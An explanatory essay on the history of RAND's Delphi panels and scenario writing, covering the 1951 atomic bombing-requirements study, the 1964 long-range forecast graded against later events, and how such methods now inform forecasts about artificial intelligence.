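# Delphi Panels and Scenario Writing from RAND to AI Forecasting

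## Why RAND needed ways to use expert judgment

Delphi and scenario writing are two methods for thinking about futures on which little data exists. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, developed both in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly with war in mind. In a Delphi study, the organisers question a panel of experts anonymously in several rounds and take a statistic of the last round's answers as the group's answer. A scenario describes a possible course of events to show how one step could lead to the next. Companies and governments later adopted both methods, and people now use them to think about artificial intelligence (AI).

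RAND still works in both ways. RAND (2025) describes a platform that pools probability forecasts from many people for policymakers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants worked through a scenario about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and the gaps in its methods.

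### RAND and its sponsors

The US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND, short for "research and development", in 1946 under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company. According to RAND's *Our History*, the aim was to keep the civilian scientists who had just helped win the Second World War, and their first assignment was to design a satellite in three weeks. In 1948 RAND split from Douglas and became an independent nonprofit. The Ford Foundation made it an interest-free loan and guaranteed another from a bank, which gave RAND $1 million to operate with, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. The foundation enlarged its loan in 1952 so that RAND could widen its research.

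The Air Force was still sponsoring RAND when Quade and Boucher turned its course for senior officers into a book, *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (1968). But RAND's researchers had considerable freedom in what they studied, and they came from fields as far apart as aerodynamics and psychology. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Nicholas Rescher, who invented Delphi, were logicians.

### Questions that past data could not settle

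A planner in 1950 had only two wartime uses of nuclear weapons to learn from, both in August 1945 against a country that had none of its own. *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America* (Dayé, 2020) describes two gaps in what American strategists knew. They did not know how far the Soviet Union had advanced in nuclear physics, or what it had learned from German scientists and data. They also had no theory of how states behave when both sides have nuclear weapons, because no one had worked one out. Bernard Brodie, an established strategist at Yale, reportedly told his wife on reading about Hiroshima that everything he had written was obsolete.

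The usual scientific way to forecast was to extend a statistical trend. Dayé reports that RAND's experts thought this inadequate, partly because there was so little data and partly because a few people's decisions could suddenly change the course of events. Alton Frye, who wrote on space policy in Quade and Boucher's book, pointed out that human adversaries, unlike the physical world, may deliberately change their behaviour to defeat a forecast.

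Planners also had to choose among weapon systems that did not yet exist. In his chapter on judgment in the same book, Edward Quade asked where one could find an expert on the accuracy of a missile whose development was still under discussion. No one could have a record of past success on that question. The only signs of competence were usually years of experience, publications and academic rank, and Quade thought their value was open to question.

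RAND's civilians did not accept military experience, an obvious alternative, as a source of authority. When an Air Force officer in the 1960s questioned the advice of Alain Enthoven, the civilian who ran the Pentagon's Office of Systems Analysis, Enthoven replied, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." *Politically unthinkable?* (Michaels, 2024) quotes the exchange and adds a similar retort by the RAND strategist Herman Kahn.

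Michaels thinks the reply is misleading. A government would use nuclear weapons only during a war or crisis, and there have been many involving nuclear powers, from the Berlin blockade and Korea to Cuba and Ukraine. Leaders chose not to use the weapons in any of them. On this view, nuclear scenarios ignored the available evidence by starting after the decision to use the bomb. This seems right about the decision itself, but the evidence is much less helpful for estimating how many bombs would knock out a set of factories, or how well an unbuilt missile would perform. Most of those crises also had not happened yet when RAND ran its first Delphi study in 1951.

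RAND's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) made a modest case for expert judgment. It sorted plans by how far ahead they reach. People predict the next day well enough to live by, and a family or a government can budget for a year. Five or ten years out, extending recent trends usually gives fairly reliable results, though it takes some intuition. Beyond that, forecasts depend mostly on intuition. Governments still build schools, redevelop cities and order weapons with ten to fifty years in view, so guesses about the distant future already shape those decisions. Gordon and Helmer concluded that planners should at least collect the guesses systematically, from people who know the subject.

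Dayé notices that this answer is circular. Decision-makers had turned to scientific experts for a way of knowing the future, and the experts proposed asking experts. Hardly anyone at RAND seems to have remarked on this. Gordon and Helmer's argument holds up despite the circularity only because it is comparative. They claimed that reasoned and explicit opinions give planners a sounder basis than unspoken ones, not that their panels' predictions were reliable.

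### A panel and a story

*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) stated that Delphi's purpose was to get the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group of experts. The alternative was a committee, and Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, listed three problems with committees: the person who talks most tends to sway the group even if others know more, irrelevant talk obscures what matters, and members feel pressure to compromise. Delphi is designed to counter each of these. Panel members answer separately and anonymously, usually by written questionnaire. Between rounds the organisers send out controlled feedback, a summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and members whose answers are far from the middle have to justify or reconsider them. At the end the organisers combine the answers into a statistic, so members don't have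 to agree. By 1967 Dalkey treated a remaining spread of opinion as the normal outcome, which is somewhat at odds with the 1963 paper's emphasis on consensus.

A scenario, by contrast, gives the reader a connected story, and one person can write it. As Quade described it, the expert starts from the present state of the world and shows, step by step, how a later one could plausibly come about. The scenario need not be a prediction. Quade added that if nobody can construct a plausible path to a feared situation, that may be evidence that the situation is unlikely. People already used the word loosely in the 1960s. Seyom Brown, who wrote the chapter on scenarios in Quade and Boucher's book, found colleagues applying it to anything from an outline of imaginary events to the settings for one run of a computer model. Brown defined a scenario as a statement of assumptions about the conditions in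 which a weapon or an organisation would have to operate. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014), corporate planners of the 1970s dropped Kahn's sequence of events and described alternative end states, regardless of the steps that led to them.

### Exploring and predicting

Gordon and Helmer opened their report by distinguishing "forecasting", which they used for mapping out possible futures, from "predicting" a single one. Errors in a forecast are harder to establish than errors in a prediction, which is wrong if something else happens. A forecast can go wrong by leaving out the future that occurs or by including one that was never possible.

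It also explains why planners spent time on events they thought improbable. Brown's example was an all-out Soviet surprise attack on the United States, which hardly any analyst expected. But the consequences would have been terrible, and American preparations affected the losses Soviet leaders expected to suffer if they attacked, and therefore how likely an attack was. Brown wanted planners to weigh both considerations along with the likelihood. Showing that a scenario is improbable is therefore not enough to dismiss it, though scenario writers can also use this argument to deflect fair criticism.

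In practice people often cross the line. Gordon and Helmer titled chapters "Predicted Scientific Breakthroughs" and "Predicted Population Trends", and they gave dates and probabilities. Authors also define the terms differently. Dayé uses "prediction" for a statement that rests on the speaker's authority alone and "forecast" for one that rests on evidence plus judgment, while most people use the two words interchangeably. It is safer to look at what an author committed to. Readers can later check a date or a probability, even if the author wrote only of possibilities in the preface.

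### Reading a panel's numbers

Suppose seven experts each estimate the probability that a major war will break out within ten years, and their answers are 2, 5, 8, 10, 20, 30 and 60 percent.

The median is the middle answer, here the fourth, so 10 percent. The quartiles mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. With seven answers they are the second and the sixth, 5 and 30 percent, and the quartile range is the span between them. In a large panel about half the answers fall within this range, but with only seven that is a rough approximation. The ordinary average is about 19 percent, nearly twice the median, because one person said 60. If that person had said 95, the average would rise to about 24 percent and the median would not change. Dalkey reported that the median had proved the most useful summary of those RAND had tried. But because the median resists extreme answers,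 it would not reflect something important that only the person at 60 percent had noticed.

RAND often asked for a date instead. In 1964, for example, one panel considered when reliable weather forecasts would arrive. Each member assigned probabilities to several periods of years, and Gordon and Helmer used these to calculate the year by which that member thought the chance had reached 50 percent. The median of these years was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988. The range between the quartiles shows only how far apart the members' 50 percent dates lie, not the period in which the event will probably happen. If seven people all named 1975, the range would be zero even if each of them was very unsure. For the same reason, convergence, the narrowing of the range from round to round, does not prove that the panel is getting closer to the truth.

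The seven answers about war are probability forecasts, which a single outcome can hardly refute. If ten years pass in peace, the person who said 2 percent looks better than the one who said 60, but neither was strictly wrong. Gordon and Helmer's real panel on war prevention gave the same median as the invented panel, a 10 percent chance of war within ten years, and a median of 25 percent within twenty-five years.

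One can check a long run of forecasts by taking all the events to which a person gave a probability of 10 percent and seeing whether about one in ten occurred, then doing the same at 20 percent, at 70 percent and so on. The match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is now called calibration. Helmer and Rescher had defined it by 1959, under the name "accuracy", in a passage that Quade and Boucher's book reprints. They saw that calibration alone was not enough to identify an expert. Where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A good forecaster must also give high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to events that do not.

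Calibration requires many questions with known answers, but RAND's clients had a few large questions whose answers would not be known for decades.

### Three tests

Three questions apply to every case, from RAND's first Delphi, which estimated how many atomic bombs a war plan would need, to the AI narratives of the 2020s. Was the output accurate? Did the procedure do better than a simpler one? Did it help anyone make a decision?

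To measure accuracy, Dalkey separated questions whose answers the organisers could look up, such as figures from an almanac, from questions about the distant future. On almanac questions, the panel's median moved towards the true figure more often than not. Dalkey admitted that on questions about the distant future, one could say only that opinions converged. Half a century later, many of the dates in those studies have passed, so their forecasts can be checked. Scenarios are harder to check. A set of several scenarios without probabilities makes very few claims that could turn out wrong, though a single scenario with dates and quantities can be wrong about specifics.

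Enthusiasts are more likely to skip the comparison with simpler procedures than any other. Sending four questionnaires two months apart, as the 1964 study did, takes far more effort than asking each expert once and taking the median. If the single round does as well, the feedback between rounds has added nothing except perhaps confidence. A scenario might be compared with a plain list of dangers or an extended trend line.

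Delphi had a poor early record of informing decisions. Sixteen years after the first study, Dalkey knew of no case in which anyone had explicitly used the method to support a specific policy decision. The exercises had shown mainly that it was workable, if often cumbersome. Scenarios had a better claim to have influenced decisions. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told a congressional committee in 1964 that the Pentagon derived its force requirements from analyses of possible conflicts, and turned to narrower comparisons of cost and effectiveness only when choosing how to meet them. If so, the choice of hypothetical wars helped determine which forces the country bought, whether or not anyone expected those wars to happen. Brown, who quoted this testimony, left open whether McNamara was describing how the Pentagon worked or how it should have worked.

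## The first Delphi: estimating how many atomic bombs a war plan would need

RAND's researchers first tested expert judgment on questions whose answers they would soon know. In *An Experiment in Estimation* (1947), Helmer, listed in RAND's catalogue as Helmer-Hirschberg, proposed testing how reliably the available staff could predict. He also suggested follow-ups on the effects of group size and additional information. Another early project used horse racing. Handicappers published forecasts daily and the results were known within 24 hours, so RAND could look for a way of combining forecasts that did better than any single handicapper.

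According to Dayé, Delphi's inventors regarded a 1948 study as its precursor. Abraham Kaplan, A. L. Skogstad and M. A. Girshick asked people to predict social and technological events, and RAND issued their results in 1949 as *The Prediction of Social and Technological Events*. They compared how often different groups were right and looked at whether success depended on the reasons people gave for their answers. Groups were right more often than the same people working alone. This gave RAND some reason to pool judgments, at least about events in the near future.

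Experts had a more demanding task in the 1951 bombing study, the first Delphi, than in the precursor study. Dayé points out that they had to work from evidence, whereas experts in the precursor study only had to predict. The 1951 study also lacked the check against events that had made the earlier work informative.

### The question

Dalkey and Helmer asked their panel to take the position of a Soviet planner choosing industrial targets in the United States. In the scenario, war would begin on 1 July 1953, and the Soviet Union would spend the first month attacking American industry with 20-kiloton atomic bombs, about as powerful as the two dropped on Japan. Each expert estimated how many bombs would have to reach their targets for an even chance of cutting American munitions output over the next two years to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been.

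Later accounts often change this question. In heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel estimates how many bombs it would take to destroy the United States. *Quantification and Utilization of Subjectively Determined Data* (Haynes, 1966) comes closer, describing an attempt to predict how well the United States could withstand a nuclear attack, but it leaves out the measure of damage. In *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, the experts estimate the probability, frequency and intensity of a Soviet attack, whereas Dalkey and Helmer took the attack as given.

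The answer depends on the details of the question. A country could lose three quarters of its munitions output and still have most of its people and houses, so the number of bombs needed to "destroy" it might be far higher. The question also counted only bombs that reached their targets. If American defences stopped half the bombs sent, the attacker would have to send twice as many. An even chance is also a low standard for a war plan, and a planner who wanted to be 90 percent sure of the result would need more bombs.

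The seven experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. The study needed economists because much of its question was economic. Answering it meant judging how long a damaged industry would take to recover, how long stocks would last in the meantime, and whether other factories could take over the work.

### What the experts learned from one another

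The panel answered five questionnaires. According to Haynes's summary of the method, the organisers asked each expert for the main number, the reasoning behind it, the factors the expert considered relevant, the expert's estimate of each factor, and the data that would allow a better answer.

Between rounds, the experts received data that one of them had requested and factors that someone on the panel had suggested might be important. The organisers tried to present each factor without revealing what the person who raised it had concluded. An economist might learn, for example, that a colleague thought stockpiles of finished parts were important, but not how many bombs that colleague thought necessary.

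This differs from the procedure that most people now call Delphi, in which members see the median and quartile range of the previous round and can move towards the median merely to avoid standing out. The first panel had less opportunity to do that, which makes its convergence somewhat more interesting. But the organisers could still have influenced the answers through their choice of which factors to pass on and how to word them.

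A hypothetical example shows how experts' answers could converge when nobody sees anyone else's total. Suppose one expert thinks that 25 plants are essential to munitions production and that each would take two bombs, for a total of 50. Another wants to hit 1,000 plants with five bombs each, for a total of 5,000. The first then learns that industries have spare capacity, and adds plants to the list. The second learns that a few kinds of plant supply all the rest, and shortens it. If both settle on about 100 plants, one allowing two bombs per plant and the other three, their new answers are 200 and 300. Most of the original disagreement was about which plants mattered, and it disappeared once both used a similar list, though that list could still be wrong.

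### From 5,000 bombs to 360

The first estimates ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000, and the last from 167 to 360. The highest estimate was initially a hundred times the lowest, but by the end it was only a little more than twice as high. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase covers the same distance, the range shrank by about five sixths. The respondent who first said 50 more than tripled that estimate, and the one who said 5,000 cut theirs by more than 90 percent.

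It is less clear how much of the final agreement came from the experts themselves. Dayé tabulates "final" and "corrected final" estimates separately, so the estimates were corrected after the experts had finished answering. heise online gives 167 to 360 as the outcome of the questionnaires and does not mention any correction. There can be good reasons to correct such answers, for instance if two people have understood a term differently or someone's total does not match the parts. But corrected figures are partly the organisers' work, so 167 to 360 should not be read as the experts' unaltered answers, and the narrow range is weaker evidence that the seven had come to agree.

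Even so, the narrowing could have mattered to a planner. An American intelligence estimate of the period tentatively put the Soviet stockpile at about 100 Nagasaki-type bombs at some time in 1953 and 200 between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. The Soviet Union could therefore cripple American munitions production as soon as the imagined war began if 50 bombs were enough, but the danger was remote if it took 5,000. The final range suggested that the stockpile would be too small in 1953 but might approach the lower figure within a year or two, without allowing for bombs that failed to reach their targets.

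There is little sign that anyone used the result in this way. According to heise online, the Navy rejected the report and the Air Force, which had the long-range bombers, welcomed it. Each service's reaction suited its interests. heise online also traces *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an influential 1958 paper by the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter, to the study. But Dalkey knew of no policy decision that was explicitly based on Delphi. Wohlstetter may have known of the estimates through his friend Helmer without basing an argument on them.

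### The date, the delay and the name

The experiment must have taken place by 1951, because the original report, *The Use of Experts for the Estimation of Bombing Requirements*, is dated November of that year. Dayé also places the first Delphi in 1951. Some sources date it to 1953, possibly because the question set the outbreak of war in July 1953.

The report dealt with how to cripple American arms production, and it stayed secret for ten years. RAND then released what its catalogue calls an unrestricted abridgement and revision. Dayé cites this version under the year 1962, and it appeared in the journal *Management Science* in 1963. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* counts the journal version as the first peer-reviewed article on Delphi. heise online wrongly identifies the abridgement as RAND's *The Systematic Use of Expert Judgment in Operations Research*, a separate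 paper about operations research as an inexact science. Most later readers therefore know the experiment only from a shortened account that its organisers wrote about a decade later.

The name came from RAND, which called the series of experiments "Project Delphi". Later histories usually credit Kaplan, a philosopher, with choosing it. The name refers to the oracle at Delphi in ancient Greece, where kings and generals consulted a priestess about their prospects in war. The comparison is not very flattering to the method, because the RAND experts had to give reasons, whereas people trusted the priestess because they believed a god spoke through her.

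### Helmer and Rescher's case for expert judgment

When Dalkey and Helmer ran the experiment, they had no worked-out theory of why expert opinion should count as scientific evidence. Helmer and Rescher tried to provide one in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (1959). Delphi's inventors had all studied with leading logical empiricists, philosophers who modelled knowledge on logic and physics, but the paper's main argument goes against what many of those philosophers taught.

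On the older view, explaining an event and predicting it are the same operation. An astronomer deduces an eclipse from the laws of motion and the positions of the sun, earth and moon. The deduction explains the eclipse if it has already happened and predicts it if it hasn't. Helmer and Rescher accepted this for the exact sciences but denied that it holds elsewhere. In the RAND edition of their paper (Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher, 1960), they count engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences as inexact.

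According to Aligica and Herritt's *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement* (2009), Helmer and Rescher argued that if a prediction need not follow strictly from laws, it need not meet the conditions for an explanation. Predictions can then draw on knowledge that nobody has turned into a theory, including what people know from long practice but cannot fully put into words. A doctor, for example, may correctly predict that a patient will get worse without being able to say which signs led to the prediction. Helmer and Rescher concluded that the inexact sciences should develop methods designed for prediction, and they named two, simulation and the systematic use of expert judgment.

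This seems right for medicine, where it would be foolish to ignore doctors until the field has exact laws. But the example works because doctors see what happens to their patients. Over the years, a doctor's predictions build up a record, which gives us reason to put some trust in the next one. Helmer and Rescher's own standards for experts call for such a record. One standard is reliability, which Haynes's thesis describes as the share of cases in which a person gives the alternative that turns out to be correct a higher probability than the others. No one had such a record for nuclear attacks on American industry or for Quade's unbuilt missile.

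Defenders of the panel can reasonably reply that although nobody had a record on the whole question, several members could have had one on parts of it. Engineers had studied what bombs did to factories in Germany and Japan, and economists knew how American industries depended on one another. Dalkey and Helmer broke the question into factors, which allows each expert to contribute where he knows most. But the parts are hard to combine. Someone may know exactly how much blast a steelworks can survive and still be badly wrong about how an economy behaves when it loses many of its main plants in a single month, which no one had ever observed. The defenders' argument is therefore a reason to consult experts, but it doesn't establish how much weight this panel's judgment deserved.

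### Why agreement could not settle the number

Haynes reports that RAND considered the first trial a success because the experts' opinions converged. That was a fair test of whether the procedure could bring people closer together. To see why it does not test accuracy, it helps to divide each expert's error into a part that the whole panel shares and a part peculiar to that person:

expert's answer = true number × shared error × personal error

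The first answers differed by multiples, so the errors are treated as factors that multiply. An expert with a shared error factor of one quarter and a personal error factor of two gives half the true number. Feedback that makes the experts think alike brings their personal errors closer together and narrows the range of answers, but it may leave the shared error unchanged. Suppose the true number was 1,000 and everyone on the panel underestimated how quickly bombed industries recover, so their answers centred on 250. A final range of 167 to 360 would look the same as if the true number had been 250.

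Such a mistake was quite possible. German arms production had kept rising until mid-1944 despite heavy bombing, which should have warned planners not to underestimate repair and improvisation. The panel could equally have erred the other way, for example by paying too little attention to the loss of transport and skilled workers. Discussion can correct a shared error if one member notices it and the organisers pass the point on, but it can also spread one persuasive member's error. Anonymity gives only partial protection, because a bad argument can persuade people even when they don't know who made it.

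The war never came, so no one learned how many bombs it would have taken. Economists could later have built a detailed model of American industry and compared its result with the panel's, but they would have had to make many of the same guesses about recovery and substitution. Dalkey and Helmer also ran only one panel, so they could not compare it with a group that answered a single round. In 1947, Helmer had proposed testing group size and the supply of information separately. Over the five questionnaires of the bombing study, the same seven people received both new data and the factors their colleagues had raised, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

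RAND's current guidance is still fairly generous about consensus. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) write in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* that it "can be used as a form of evidence". Consensus is evidence when the panel members have relevant knowledge and have reached their views more or less independently, because they are then unlikely to all make the same mistake. But each round of feedback makes the answers less independent, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than the same agreement in the first. To find out whether the rounds also brought answers closer to the truth, RAND had to use questions with known answers, as it did in the experiments Dalkey (1969) reported in *The Delphi Method*.

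## The 1964 long-range forecast and how its predictions turned out

RAND's 1964 long-range forecast is much easier to check than the 1951 panel's estimate, which no one could test because the war it concerned never happened. Gordon and Helmer asked experts when specific things would happen, from cheap contraception to mining on the Moon, and most of the dates the experts gave have now passed.

### Six panels with changing members

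The study had six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and future weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND, 7 were RAND consultants and 40 came from outside. Engineers, physical scientists and mathematicians made up more than 60 percent of the total. Only nine were social scientists, though many of the questions were about society. The science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke took part.

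Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. An average of 14.5 people per panel replied in each round, but the respondents often changed. The attendance figures in Gordon and Helmer's appendix imply that 36 people served on the science panel at some point and that only three of them answered all four questionnaires, as did four of the 26 on the automation panel. Some newcomers were volunteers from other panels, because everyone received copies of all the questionnaires.

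That weakens the study as a trial of Delphi, because someone who answers only once cannot respond to the feedback.

### How a forecast moved from 2050 to 1983

One of the science panel's items shows how hard it is to interpret changes between rounds. In the first questionnaire, the organisers asked for inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. They condensed the replies into 49 items, including the "popular use of personality control drugs".

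In the second round, members gave probabilities for several periods of years, as they did for weather forecasts. For the drugs, the median year at which the probability reached 50 percent was 2050, and the quartiles were 1984 and 2050. But the last period on the form was "later than 2013", so the 2050 figure must partly reflect how the organisers converted that answer into a year.

The organisers suspected that members had understood the item differently. In the third round they asked about the "socially widely accepted" use of non-narcotic drugs, and now asked directly for the 50 percent year. The median fell to 2000, with quartiles of 1980 and 2033. For the last round they reworded the item again to exclude alcohol and specify changes in personality. The median fell to 1983, with quartiles of 1980 and 2000.

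The apparent growth in agreement may partly reflect changes in the panel. Eleven people returned the second questionnaire and 23 returned the fourth, so at least 12 of those in the last round had not taken part when the item first received dates. The feedback doesn't explain the shift well either. Before the last round, the organisers passed on a minority's reasons for expecting a later date, which were that research on such drugs had barely begun and that public hostility would slow it down, yet the median moved 17 years earlier. Gordon and Helmer thought the sample too small and the membership too unstable for firm conclusions, and could only conjecture that the sharper wording had helped to narrow the range.

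The same caution applies to the overall figure for convergence. On repeated questions, the last quartile range was typically five eighths as wide as the first, but the organisers chose which questions to repeat. After the second round, they judged that the science panel already agreed on 10 of its 49 items and selected 17 of the other 39 for further work. Nobody knows whether opinions would have converged on the remaining 22.

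It is also unclear whether the forecast about drugs came true. Valium went on sale in the United States in 1963 and Prozac in the late 1980s, and millions of people took them. But doctors prescribed both mainly as treatments, and the item seems to describe people taking drugs to alter their personalities. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that many past forecasts were too imprecise to judge, and that the information needed to check precise ones could be hard to find.

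### The forecasts and the events

Some of the items are clear enough to grade. Gordon and Helmer listed events in order of their median dates, so where the table gives two years for a median, they are the earliest and latest it could be, given the item's position in the list.

| Forecast | Panel's median (quartiles) | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, cheap and effective contraception | 1970 (1970–1983) | Available by 1970; the first pill had American approval in 1960 |
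| Automatic translation | Between 1971 and 1975 | Free online translation spread in the 2000s and became good in the 2010s |
| People land on the Moon and return | Between 1968 and 1970 | 1969 |
| Permanent lunar base | By 1984 | No base |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No fusion power station |
| World population in 2000 | 5.1 billion | About 6.1 billion |
| Major war within 25 years | 20 or 25 percent | No such war |

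The successful forecasts in this list were fairly easy to make. Bauman (2020), in RAND's retrospective on the study, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, counts oral contraception among the forecasts that came true. The pill was already on sale when the panel met, so the panel only had to judge how quickly it would become cheap and common. The Moon landing was already a national programme with a deadline. The space panel agreed closely about the following 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the timetable its members expected to keep.

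The space panel's predictions for the years after that timetable ended were poor. It expected crews to fly past Mars and Venus by 1984 and to land on Mars by 2000. No one has done either, and no one has landed on the Moon since December 1972. The panel made all these mistakes because it assumed that governments would keep spending on space as they had in the early 1960s.

Fusion differs because researchers kept working on it. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy from a fusion experiment than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but that is still a long way from a power station. The panel's upper quartile was 2000, so at least three quarters of its members gave dates for an even chance of fusion power that were far too early.

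The panels' picture of the year 2000 gives a rough test of their calibration. It consisted largely of events with median dates between 1984 and 2000, so the panels gave each at least an even chance of happening by 2000. If the panels were well calibrated, more than half should have happened by then. The picture included fusion power, regional weather control, general immunisation against bacteria and viruses, people on Mars, mining on the Moon and a universal language, none of which had come about by 2000. The clearest success was the correction of hereditary defects by genetic methods, which doctors began to attempt in 1990.

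#### Population

Population can be forecast more simply by extending the trend, but the panel deliberately forecast slower growth than that, mainly because it expected people to accept birth control. It put the population at 4.3 billion in 1984, when the real figure was about 4.8 billion, and its forecast for 2000 was a billion too low. Gordon and Helmer started from a population of 3.1 billion. At 2 percent a year, roughly the growth rate of the early 1960s, that would have become about 6.5 billion by 2000, which is considerably closer to the real figure than the panel's forecast.

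The trend line does much worse over a longer period. It would give about 47 billion people in 2100, while the United Nations projected in 2024 that there would be about 10 billion. The panel's median forecast for 2100 was 8 billion, which the world passed in 2022. The experts were right that growth would slow, but they expected the slowdown too early.

#### War

The war panel's forecast is the hardest to grade, because it is a single probability. No major war broke out in the 25 years, which is consistent with a forecast of 20 or 25 percent but hardly confirms it. (Gordon and Helmer gave both figures in different parts of their report.)

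Estimates of the danger fell between June 1963 and January 1964. Among members who answered both times, none raised their ten-year estimate, and the typical member cut it by a fifth. Gordon and Helmer thought events had made people more hopeful. This is plausible, since the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in August 1963 limiting nuclear tests. The change also shows a disadvantage of leaving months between rounds, because news as well as feedback can change people's answers.

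The panel then estimated how far its favoured policies would reduce the danger of world war. The group's median estimate of the danger over ten years fell by 75 percent, but the median of the members' individual reductions was only 25 percent. For 25 years the two figures were 70 and 33 percent. In their picture of 1984, Gordon and Helmer wrote that good policy could raise the chance of avoiding a world war from 80 or 85 percent to 95 percent. That fits the large fall in the group's medians. The typical member's own reduction would raise the chance to somewhat under 90 percent.

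One panelist objected that publishing a forecast might change the outcome. Gordon and Helmer did not believe their study would affect history, but they gave a mathematical answer. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of an event after forecasters have announced a probability of *x*. A forecast is consistent if *f*(*x*) = *x*.

Suppose that the chance of war is 30 percent if no one publishes a forecast, and that each 10 points of announced probability alarm governments enough to reduce the real chance by 5 points. A forecast of 30 percent would be wrong, because announcing it would lower the chance to 15 percent. Announcing 20 percent would lower the chance to exactly 20 percent, so that forecast is consistent. If *f*, which gives the real chance for each announced chance, has no sudden jumps, at least one consistent forecast always exists, and exactly one exists when announcements are self-defeating.

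This answers the charge that such forecasting is logically circular, though in practice no one knows *f*. Self-fulfilling announcements are also a bigger problem than Gordon and Helmer's answer suggests, because more than one forecast may be consistent. If announcing 20 percent would make the chance 20 percent and announcing 60 percent would make it 60, the forecaster partly chooses the outcome by choosing which number to announce.

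### What the automation panel expected of machines

In the second round, the automation panel considered when computing machines would become "the most significant intelligence on earth". The median answer was in the twenty-first century, and the upper quartile was "never". The organisers then replaced the question with one they could define more easily, about a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". In the third round, the median for this machine was 1995 and the quartiles were 1985 and 2025. Before the fourth round, the organisers explained that the machine would only have to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median then moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

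Current AI models can read such questions, and by late 2026 they were solving open problems in mathematics far harder than anything in an IQ test. The exact year in which a machine first met the panel's condition is hard to name, partly because test questions may appear in a model's training data. But it was in the 2020s, so the panel's median was more than 30 years too early. The panel's answers became less accurate as they converged. The third round's range extended to 2025, but by the last round the upper quartile had moved earlier, to 2000, and the range missed the event by more than two decades.

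The new wording made the question easier to check but less important. People with very high IQ scores usually have many other abilities, and a machine can score well on the same test without them. Whether computers are the most significant intelligence on earth is still debatable.

The panel also got the order of events wrong. It expected household and refuse-collecting robots slightly before the IQ machine, but machines that can write essays and computer programs are now common, while robots that can do general housework are still rare. The panel did expect factories to produce computers "with motivation by education" before 1990, which is an odd phrase but a fairly good anticipation of machines that learn their behaviour through training.

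The second questionnaire included two of the panel's best ideas: personal, pocket-size, high-speed computers and a permanent telephone number for each individual. Neither is among the 25 developments in the final chart. If the organisers had kept them, the study could have been credited with anticipating the smartphone.

#### Links between brains and computers

Both the science and automation panels considered a direct link between the brain and a computer that would extend human intelligence. The science panel's median date was 2020, with quartiles of 1990 and never. The automation panel's was 2010, with quartiles of 1985 and 2600. Surgeons have since implanted devices that let paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, but these restore abilities rather than extend intelligence, so both medians were too early. The enormous ranges were more informative than the medians in this case,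 because they showed that the experts had very little idea.

#### Unemployment

Almost everyone on the automation panel thought automation would cause serious unemployment. A third expected social upheaval, and the majority believed governments could prevent it with suitable measures. The panel liked retraining and the creation of new kinds of job best, and laws to protect service jobs from automation least. Members' ratings of how effective, desirable and likely the measures were were closely correlated. This may be because governments tend to adopt good ideas, or because members overestimated the likelihood of policies they favoured.

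The panel expected automation of offices and services to displace a quarter of the existing workforce sometime between 1974 and 1979. Gordon and Helmer went further, warning that a majority of people might become "economically useless" and that earning a living could turn into a privilege. Machines did take over many office tasks, but the number of employed Americans rose from about 68 million in 1963 to about 99 million in 1979.

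One respondent objected that technology had no relation to the level of employment and was changing no faster than it had for a century. This view proved much more accurate for the following 15 years, but Gordon and Helmer printed it only in an appendix of quotations. Because the organisers summarised opinion with medians and majority views, a lone dissenter's view could easily be lost. The organisers later regretted not pressing harder for minority reasons.

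The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) asks how so many serious people could have been so wrong about automation in the 1960s. That false alarm is only weak evidence that present fears about AI are mistaken, because AI can now do far more office work than the computers of the 1970s could. The panel also expected international agreements guaranteeing everyone a minimum income by 2024, paid for by the high output of automated industry. As Bauman notes, a few countries have experimented with basic incomes, but there is no worldwide scheme.

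### Japan's national surveys

RAND's study was a single exercise with a few dozen people. Japan has built a much larger record by running national Delphi surveys on science and technology about every five years since 1971, and later assessors have checked how the forecasts turned out. The eleventh survey alone put 702 topics to about 5,300 experts in two rounds, according to *第11回科学技術予測調査 ST Foresight 2019 の概要* (2019), from the government's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP).

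Institute for Future Engineering (2023), which reassessed surveys from the 1990s, describes how assessors decide whether each technology now exists. They sort the topics by field and make a first judgment of realised, partly realised or not realised. They then search public sources for evidence on the technologies that seem to exist. If the evidence is inconclusive, they send a questionnaire to NISTEP's network of experts, and groups of specialists make the final decision.

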